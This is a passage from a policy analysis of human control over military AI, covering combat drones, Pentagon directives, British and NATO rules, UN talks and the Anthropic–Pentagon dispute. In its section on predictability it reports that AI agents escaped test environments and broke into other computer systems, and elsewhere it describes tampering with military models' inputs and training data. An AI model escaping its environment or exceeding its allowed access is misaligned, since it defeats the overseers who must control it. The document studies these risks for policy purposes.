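Officials have also given different answers about how long a person will keep this authority. In DefenseScoop's *'Live, live, die'*, an Air Force official expected a nearby pilot to approve attacks with a button or a mark on a screen, "at least early on". The official thought some electronic or cyber attacks might need approval too, because they could do as much harm as a missile. More recently, officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year* that people would keep the authority through developmental testing. The July announcement calls human oversight a "foundational principle" and gives no end date.

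All of this comes from tests. No published account describes a CCA in combat, but both types went into production in June 2026. The Air Force wants 500 ready for combat by 2032 and eventually a fleet of 1,000. Officials say each costs about a third as much as an F-35A, or roughly $28 million at the F-35A's current average price, so commanders can send them where they would hesitate to send a pilot. Test flights of the YFQ-42A stopped for about a month in spring 2026 after a crash.

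Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, has gone further by hitting a physical object in flight. In December 2025 it struck a "fighter-class target drone" with an AIM-120 missile, Breaking Defense reports. According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F found and tracked the target, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot. The MQ-28 adjusted its own position before firing. The two crews therefore relied on it to be in the right place, but a person made the decision to attack. Turkey has also fired an air-to-air missile from an uncrewed jet.

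### Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack alone

Ukrainian forces use machines that are simpler than a CCA but can be harder for a person to stop. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by watching live video from its camera. Jamming often breaks the radio link near the target, and hills and buildings can break it too, because the drone drops low on its final approach. Without the link, an ordinary drone usually misses.

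Several companies now sell a small computer that can steer a drone through the last seconds of an attack. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks on to it. The computer then tracks that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the drone loses its link to the pilot. If the link fails, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian car stops beside the target or the lock slips to a different vehicle.

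Ukraine uses this equipment on a large scale. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The true figure must vary a lot with jamming, weather and the unit's skill. If the estimate is roughly right, it explains why units want drones that can fly the last stretch alone.

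A drone that completes an attack on a target the pilot chose is much like a guided missile that needs no human input after launch. It has no continuing role, and nobody adjusts their own work to its choices, so it is not a teammate, even though its last few seconds involve less human control than anything a CCA has done in tests. A drone that lost its link and then searched for its own target would be closer to the radar-hunting munition.

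Armies can also counter jamming without handing the attack to software. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control throughout the attack, though the cable limits range and can snag.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, to get drones and robots into use faster across all the services. He drew on the war in Ukraine, which showed the need for a system that can adapt more than the value of any one type of drone. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command would link buying equipment with using it in operations, so that troops, engineers and companies could change a design together.

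The Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) would be the US military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). A combatant command directs forces from several services, either in one region or for one kind of operation. The services themselves, such as the Army and Navy, normally recruit, train and equip those forces. AutoWarCom would have "service-like authorities", so it would do some of both, as the special operations command already does. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would also set up its own component. The Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, according to *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (Xinhua, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

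A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, signed a one-page memo on 30 November, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, published the details on 2 December. The memo sets four dates:

- By 4 December 2026, the team must send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
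- By 31 December, it must confer with Congress about the command's powers over buying equipment and its service-like authorities.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon must nominate the first permanent commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command must reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can begin its work.

So far the plan changes only organisation. A new combatant command needs legislation, which AutoWarCom does not yet have. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Either route would move authority over budgets, equipment, training and forces from some people to others. Neither the announcement nor the memo, as Vincent reports them, lets a machine do anything new or changes who must approve an attack. What machines may do and who must approve attacks depend on the rules for weapons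 and on each commander's orders.

The command could still affect human control indirectly. If it succeeds, units will have many more uncrewed systems, and a unit without enough operators will want systems that need less attention. The new career fields could help by producing specialists who know what the machines can and cannot do.

### Are current uses still augmentation?

The answer depends on the type of system:

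| Type of system | Is "augmentation" accurate? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maven and GenAI.mil | Yes | A setting that sends results onward without a person |
| Agent Network | Yes for decisions about targets; doubtful for watching the feeds | Staff give up watching the feeds themselves, or agents begin to carry out plans |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | For now, though they already have assigned roles | The board lets an agent do a task unsupervised |
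| Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the MQ-28 | Not when the orders are broad; people still authorise firing | Permission to fire at any target that fits a description |
| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Only until the link breaks | Software that searches for its own target |

The claim that "current uses are augmentation" is true for most people who work with military AI today. Maven alone has far more users than there are pilots who have flown with a collaborative combat aircraft. The claim also holds for most staff work and intelligence, where a person must act on the software's output before anything happens.

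The claim is out of date for uncrewed vehicles. Test aircraft already carry out tasks that crewed aircraft rely on, and thousands of cheap drones can finish an attack after their pilots lose contact with them. People still choose the targets in the best-documented cases, but machines may do much else without being asked.

The claim could become false soonest in cyber defence. Army Cyber Command's board could decide at its next meeting to let an agent work alone, whereas the Air Force needs years to build its fleet. The board's decision would require no new equipment and might not be announced publicly.

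## What do current rules say about the human role?

The main American, British and NATO rules on military AI do not distinguish between systems that support an operator and systems with roles of their own. The rules that apply only to weapons are fairly specific about what people must do, but those that apply to all military AI are mostly broad principles. Few specific rules therefore apply to an AI agent with an ongoing role in a headquarters, however many people depend on it.

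### Directive 3000.09 and who selects the target

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can watch and stop.
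- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Under the US definition, a person must select a semi-autonomous weapon's target, but its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to its target. Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after losing their radio link would count as semi-autonomous because a pilot picked the target. A munition that searches an area for an enemy radar would count as autonomous.

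Whether a Collaborative Combat Aircraft counts as a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon depends on the pilot's order. If the pilot picks one track and the aircraft decides when to fire, the aircraft is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. The same is true if the pilot selects a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An order to attack "any hostile bomber that enters this area" describes a category of target, so an aircraft built to carry it out would be an autonomous weapon.

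### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers of both kinds of weapon to allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". A weapon can meet this requirement without a person approving every engagement, though people often assume otherwise. The directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that engage targets without further input, and sets out how the Pentagon can approve them.

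A commander can exercise this judgement earlier, when deciding whether to use the weapon, and where, when and against what. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of human judgement suits every situation. This standard gives commanders more discretion than meaningful human control, which requires timely, informed choices.

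The directive also has firmer requirements. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Operators need training, controls they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications link, it must not choose new targets.

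### Senior review and exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before they are fielded. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy are approvers at both stages. The third approver is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

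Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

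The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

These weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover Army Cyber Command's agents, whether they defend or attack networks. It also does not cover an uncrewed aircraft that carries only sensors, even if a fighter pilot relies on it to watch half the sky.

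The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in the summer of 2026, when *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) described its standard as established policy that "has lacked a clear definition". In the same month, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the directive's definitions. The directive may have been revised since then. A law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing it, but does not require him to tell the public.

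### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is mainly about speed. In the memo, the Department of War (2026) tells its leaders that moving too slowly is a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he tells staff to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification.

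The public text contains nothing about human control of decisions, Directive 3000.09, or the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. A classified annex might contain limits that the public text lacks.

Under the US Department of Defense's 2020 principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff must use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. They must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to all the department's AI, whether or not it is used in combat.

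The memo leaves out the principles but does not repeal them. The omission matters less for weapons than for an agent in a planning office. Directive 3000.09 sets its own requirements for weapons and also applies the principles to those that use AI. For the planning agent, the principles are among the few department-wide statements of what people must do. The memo orders the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, which could weaken the principles without anyone formally withdrawing them.

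The memo passage with "Responsible AI" in its heading is about the models the department buys. It bars models with ideological "tuning" and directs officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, a demand central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Under that wording, a supplier cannot use its own policy to block a lawful use of its model. The remaining limits come from the law and the Pentagon's own rules, so gaps in those rules matter more.

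The Pentagon can also waive many of its own rules. The memo creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, but it lets only the deputy secretary waive its senior review. The memo does not address whether the board could waive that review.

Parts of the strategy push towards teammate roles. According to the memo, staff in an "AI-first" force should redesign their work as if today's AI had existed when that work was first designed, rather than just add AI to existing ways of working. In a headquarters, this could easily mean giving an agent a job that used to be split among several officers, but the memo has no test for when an agent may take over a task. Each of its seven main projects has a "single accountable leader" who has to show progress every month, which is different from answering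 for what an agent does once it is in use.

In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump had also directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

### What Congress may add

Congress has so far mainly required disclosure. Besides the rule about changes to the directive, a law passed in 2024 requires the Pentagon to report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

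The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, finished on 10 June, would go further by writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft also spells out what the phrase requires. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end what it is doing, and take manual control if it fails. They must receive adequate data while it runs, and the system must keep records of how it selected its targets.

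The draft would also make the directive's review process a legal requirement, so a board that can waive only non-statutory rules could not waive it. A new repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so these measures would not necessarily slow adoption. The office that would have to test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

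Senator Mark Kelly wanted his provision to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee's text refers to "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", so it would do little to govern an agent whose job is to move tanker aircraft or watch a network.

The committee's draft is similarly limited on nuclear weapons. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, but the committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target them. An AI system could therefore shape the target list a president sees, as long as the president makes the final decision.

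The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has a section on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels, but it is still a bill and not yet binding. The Senate committee's wording will become law only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

### British and NATO rules

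*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy the UK Ministry of Defence published alongside its 2022 Defence AI Strategy, covers all the ministry's AI-enabled systems, from logistics planning software to missiles. It requires the ministry to establish who is responsible for each system and to explain how people control it and what the limits of that control are.

For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". A person might supervise the weapon in real time or set limits on its operation beforehand. So, like the US directive, the policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The government has also said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

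In November 2024, the ministry turned its principles into instructions for staff, called JSP 936. The document requires each main defence organisation to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how it applies the principles. These officers published a report on their work in 2025. Such reports are useful, but the officers belong to the organisations whose projects they check.

An AI refuelling planner in a British headquarters would therefore need a responsible person and an account of how people control it. The US directive would require neither. But JSP 936 matches checking to risk, so the planner would get closer checks only if somebody noticed that its role had expanded and reassessed the risk.

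In 2021, NATO members adopted six principles of responsible use that also cover all military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. A human must be clearly responsible for each use of AI, and people must be able to detect unintended consequences and step in, for example by switching a system off. The principles are political commitments, and each country decides how to apply them to its own forces.

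Switching a system off is a good safeguard when it only advises, because people can carry on without it. It is riskier when others depend on the system. If an officer switches off an AI refuelling planner while six fighters are on their way to a tanker, somebody has to take over the schedule at once. Neither the British principles nor NATO's require a trained person to be ready to do so.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

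Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In 2019 they endorsed non-binding guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. The conference ended on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), countries agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding.

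The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could view it less favourably.

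Countries also disagree about which weapons a treaty would cover. According to Breaking Defense, China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off once it starts. The American definition also covers weapons that attack by themselves while an operator watches, ready to stop them. China could therefore support a ban that would affect almost none of the weapons that armed forces want to build.

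Even a strong treaty would leave out most AI agents, such as those that plan supply routes or sort intelligence, because the talks are about weapons that select and attack targets.

### What the US and China said in November

The day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a CNBC interview that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the broadest statement about military AI that year. It would apply to planning as well as weapons, so it could cover much of what existing rules leave out.

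But Bessent described the agreement in three ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement even when an AI agent reroutes a tanker. Under the last, one person could approve an operation and AI could make all the decisions within it. "Involved" could mean approving a decision or just hearing about it.

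The Chinese government's account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not say that Trump agreed to this. It also contains no pledge about military decisions, so the evidence for one is what Bessent said on television.

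China and the United States have put other AI agreements in writing. After an earlier summit in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's statement included that pledge, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and the official Chinese summary echoed it.

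Neither government can hold the other to a particular version of the Shenzhen conversation unless they publish an agreed text, though Bessent's account may well be accurate. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

### Which systems fall through the gap

The US rules look quite different when applied to systems that hold, or might come to hold, roles of their own:

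| System | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | What else governs the human role? |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft sent to attack one chosen track | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon, without senior review | The pilot's orders and the rules of engagement |
| The same aircraft, built to attack any bomber in an area | Yes, as an autonomous weapon, with senior review | The same |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | No, because it exempts cyber capabilities | The 2020 principles and the command's own board |
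| Agent Network | Not while it only advises | The 2020 principles and the department's promise that it will not select or strike targets |
| An agent that runs a refuelling schedule | No, because it is not a weapon | The 2020 principles and the commander's orders |

At least one general principle applies to each of the five systems, but only the two armed aircraft must also meet detailed rules on autonomy, which cover testing, controls and operator training.

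Agent Network is a harder case. If its agents started passing targets straight to a weapon without an operator selecting them, the agents and the weapon together would do what the directive defines as autonomous, and Pentagon lawyers would have good reason to apply the directive to both. But an agent that only decides which five of 300 possible targets an officer sees does not meet that definition, because the officer still selects the target.

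Civilian law does not fill the gap either. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A US-led political declaration of 2023 comes closer, because its definition of military AI includes decision support as well as weapons. The more than 50 countries that have endorsed it committed to having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, but the declaration is not binding, and each country decides which uses have high consequences.

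The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to include protections for military AI in general, not just weapons, in the 2027 defence act. This would make more sense for AI agents than another rule about weapons, provided the protections depended on what an agent does and who relies on it.

### Do existing law and the chain of command already cover it?

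Some military lawyers would say the gap is smaller than it looks, because the law of armed conflict applies whatever technology a force uses. Attackers must distinguish between civilians and combatants, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if they expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* assigns these duties to people rather than weapons, so an officer who attacks a target on an AI agent's advice has the same duties as one who acts on a sergeant's advice.

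The chain of command covers much of the rest. Commanders have long given subordinates standing authority to act within limits while remaining answerable for the result. An AI agent cannot hold a rank or face a court martial, so a commander who gives it a task is still answerable for how the agent carries it out. On this view, special rules for AI teammates could do harm, because they would soon be out of date and might lead officers to think that the machine had taken on some of their responsibility.

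This is a good reason not to write a separate law for every new kind of agent. It is strongest for targeting, where the duties are detailed and lawyers already advise commanders, and much weaker for other work. The law of armed conflict mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded from the effects of war. Few of its rules cover a scheduling error that leaves a force's own aircrew without fuel, and it generally does not apply to an agent that defends a network in peacetime.

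The chain of command does apply in those cases and determines who answers for an agent, but it does not ensure that this person knows how the agent works, sees what it is doing or has time to stop it. It works best when a commander has deliberately given the agent its authority. The refuelling planner gained its authority when a staff officer changed a setting, so its commander may not know there is anything to supervise.

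## Why keep defence AI in a supporting role, and why not?

Current rules leave commanders a lot of room to decide whether an AI system should support people or have a task of its own. The usual reasons for keeping it in a supporting role are that AI may be unreliable, unpredictable or easy to deceive, that it lacks legal judgement, that people lose their skills when machines do the work, and that the public and allies may not accept it. Each reason is much stronger for some tasks than for others.

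### Reliability

AI systems learn from past data and simulations, and wars soon produce situations that resemble neither. A system may then make a serious mistake while appearing to work normally. If a person is still responsible for the task, they have a chance to catch the mistake before anyone acts on it. On this argument, AI should only advise until it has proved reliable in the conditions it will face.

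Walker and Smeddle write in a May 2024 UK government concept note that models trained on hypothetical scenarios may behave uncertainly in volatile environments. They add that an enemy may hide information, and that people are better than machines at guessing what is missing. AI has improved greatly since then, but a new war still brings weapons and tactics that are not in any training data.

People also fail in unfamiliar conditions, particularly when they are tired or frightened, so a machine should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the task. In *AI*, a podcast from the US Army War College, Scharre and Sparrow (2023) debate what follows from that comparison. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, argues that only accuracy and reliability matter for some tasks, such as driving, where letting a machine take over saves lives if it drives more safely than a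 person.

An air force could make this comparison for the refuelling planner by counting delays and fuel shortages under the AI agent and under the staff who used to run the schedule. The results would be weaker evidence at the start of a war, when neither the agent nor the staff has faced that enemy. The agent also poses a risk that a tired officer does not, because fifty headquarters running the same model may all make the same mistake on the same night.

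Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, has asked people who expected AI to outperform humans whether they would build submarines with no room for a crew, and few would.

### Predictability

People have to plan around a teammate, so they need to know roughly what it will do. AI agents do not always keep to their tasks. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other computer systems. A commander might reasonably let such an agent write advice but not run a network.

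This argument applies mainly to general-purpose agents, which can write code, send messages and use many tools. Software that keeps an uncrewed jet in formation can only move the jet, so testers can check much more of what it might do. The risk also depends on what a system can reach, whatever its role. With enough network access, an agent that only searches archives for an analyst could do as much damage as one with a standing job.

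Narrow systems can still surprise people. Scharre notes that chess and Go programs have made moves whose value experts understood only later in the game. He could imagine armed forces welcoming a machine's speed and precision but hesitating over moves they cannot explain. Restricting a system to a few actions limits the harm it can do, but people may still not know which action it will choose.

### Legal judgement

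The law of armed conflict requires militaries to tell civilians from combatants and to judge proportionality, which means weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Both duties depend on context. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer, and the value of destroying a bridge depends on what the commander plans to do next. If AI cannot weigh this context, it can supply facts for the decision but should not make it.

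Sparrow and Henschke (2023) reply in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that context can also make the decision easy. In a particular area or battle, every enemy submarine, tank or fighter aircraft may be a lawful target, and they judge that existing AI can distinguish these from civilian objects. The commander makes the hard judgement in advance, so the machine only has to recognise these types of target.

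That works better under the sea, where there are few civilians, than in a town, where the tank's crew may be trying to surrender or a family may be sheltering behind the tank. A commander who approved the attack that morning could not have known about either.

### Skill and engagement

People stay good at a job by doing it. If a machine takes over, they get less practice and may pay less attention, so they may be unable to step in when it fails. In Sparrow's example, a force that lets AI direct its battles might plan to bring back human generals if it starts losing, but by then they might no longer have the skill. Recruitment could suffer too. Sparrow imagines the one or two mechanics aboard a submarine whose computer chooses what to attack, and asks why anyone would join up to be "fodder for the machines".

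But people can stay engaged in a job without doing every part of it. Kaushal and colleagues argue that handing some tasks to machines frees people to think about the enemy's plans. Armed forces can also protect skills by running exercises with the AI switched off.

Involving a person does not always improve the result. Scharre recalls that a person and a chess program working together used to beat either one alone, but the programs are now so strong that the human "just gets in the way". War has no fixed board or complete set of rules, so people may contribute more to it than they do to chess, but that needs testing for each task. Sparrow is also wary of the promise that machines will take only the routine work, because anyone selling AI to professionals would promise that.

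### Deception and tampered data

An enemy will try to fool any AI system that matters. Walker and Smeddle describe how an attacker can alter what a system sees, so that it classes a weapon as a harmless object, or slip false material into its training data. Altered images that fool one model often fool others, so the attacker may not need access to the military's own system. If the system acts by itself, the deception leads straight to an action, but if it only advises, a person might notice the deception first.

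Soldiers have long fooled one another with dummy tanks and false radio traffic, so keeping a person in charge does not remove the risk of deception. Developers can defend a model by training it on deceptive examples, cleaning its data and comparing the answers of several models. Walker and Smeddle add that military training data may be harder to tamper with because it is private. They expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other.

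A person is a useful check on an AI system only if they have access to evidence from outside it. If someone tampers with the system so that it leaves a missile launcher off an analyst's list, the analyst has no reason to look for the launcher. The risk of tampering is therefore a reason to have independent sensors and second sources, which are as necessary when the AI acts as a teammate as when it acts as an adviser.

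### Legitimacy with the public and allies

A democracy's armed forces need the support of the public, allies and their own soldiers. If they accept AI only when a person makes the decisions, a force that gives AI a larger role may lose recruits, votes in parliament or an ally's permission to fly from its bases.

In RUSI's *Trust in AI*, Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill agree that trust is essential but doubt that human control secures it. They call insisting on meaningful human control "no longer an adequate response", because AI will play a part in so much of command. They want commanders who understand AI systems well enough to challenge them, and new training and headquarters to support those commanders. However, they assume that trust is needed and do not measure what the public would accept.

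Public opinion could also favour a teammate role. If a pilot dies on a mission that an uncrewed aircraft could have flown, the pilot's parents may ask why the air force sent a person. Allies also differ on AI's role. NATO's shared principles require a responsible human, but they still allow AI to have a role of its own.

### The case for teammate roles

Some tasks happen too fast for people. The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system is a radar-controlled Gatling gun that shoots down incoming fire. Sparrow and Henschke note that it can work without supervision, but that US doctrine requires a person to authorise engagements to avoid hitting friendly forces. They suspect this person is unlikely to overrule the machine. Cyber defence is similar, because malicious software can spread through a network while an officer is reading the alert. An agent with permission to disconnect an infected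 computer at once could contain the damage. The need for speed is a good argument for delegating brief, well-defined tasks, but few decisions in a campaign plan have to be made in seconds.

Lost communications are another reason to give AI more than a supporting role. If an enemy jams the link to an uncrewed aircraft that depends on constant orders, it has to turn back or circle, but an aircraft with its own task, such as watching a valley, can carry on. Kaushal and colleagues treat awareness in "denied environments", areas that an enemy tries to close to other forces, as one of the main aims of teaming. The case is weaker for attacks, because nobody can call off an attack while the link is down.

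Armed forces may also have too few people to operate their machines. A fighter pilot cannot steer several Collaborative Combat Aircraft while flying another jet. The number of machines one person can manage at once, called fan-out, can rise when each machine needs fewer instructions. Kaushal and colleagues expect a similar gain in headquarters, where automation could let smaller staffs control more forces. They caution that machines also create jobs for people who repair and supply them.

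The most appealing argument is that fewer soldiers would die. Robots can dispose of bombs, scout, or attack through heavy air defences. Kaushal and colleagues suggest that in a limited war, governments might negotiate after losing many machines but few people. They expect less benefit in a total war, where states would fight on and casualties could be as high as before. An enemy might also target people away from the battlefield, as Iraq did in 1991 when it fired a missile at a US barracks in Saudi Arabia.

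However, much of this safety comes from taking people out of the vehicle, which does not require the vehicle to make choices. A soldier who steers a bomb-disposal robot from behind a wall is already safer, even though the robot only augments the soldier. Protecting soldiers justifies a teammate role only where remote control would fail or need too many operators.

### Would rivals hold back?

Supporters of teammate roles also argue that restraint is dangerous if rivals do not share it. If China lets AI agents command units and this makes its forces faster, a country that waits for human decisions could lose. Sparrow thinks this pressure could force militaries to adopt AI command, even if they only believe that the enemy has done so.

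There is better evidence about rivals' abilities than about their intentions. Kaushal and colleagues argue that Britain and the United States cannot count on a lasting lead in AI, because China's research base is comparable to the West's. This shows that China could build capable AI teammates, but not that its generals would give them more authority than American generals would.

China's public statements on nuclear weapons and human control of AI suggest restraint, but they are weak evidence of it. They are hard to check, and China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons would leave it free to build most such weapons.

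Armed forces do not always adopt a technology as soon as it works. In 2023 Scharre observed that the Pentagon talked about AI constantly but spent only about 1% of its budget on it. Scharre also pointed to sailors who resisted steam engines because they saw climbing masts as part of being a sailor. The Pentagon has since become much keener to adopt AI quickly, but Chinese officers may also have habits and jobs to protect.

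Even if a rival delegates more to AI, copying it makes sense only where the delegation works. A country helps its opponent if its unreliable agents send fuel to the wrong airfields. Competition with rivals is therefore a good reason to test AI in teammate roles and to prepare for enemies that use it that way, but not to give AI a task before it is ready.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

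In 2026 some of these arguments reached the courts, after Anthropic insisted on limits to how its AI could be used and the US government refused to accept any from a supplier. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms already allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

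Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limit on weapons by telling the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. For the limit on surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose.

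The Pentagon's case was about who decides. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". According to Michael's later account, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an incoming attack would hardly have time to wait for an answer.

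Todd Blanche, speaking for the government as attorney general, put the principle more broadly, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of technology they depend on.

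When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite decisions.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department was running it. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see whether the department obeyed them. The court stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

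The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled two to one for the government on 25 September, under the other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. Both judges in the majority had focused on how hard AI is to predict at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of them, Judge Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had argued for limiting what its model did because the model was unreliable, but the judges saw unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon remove it altogether.

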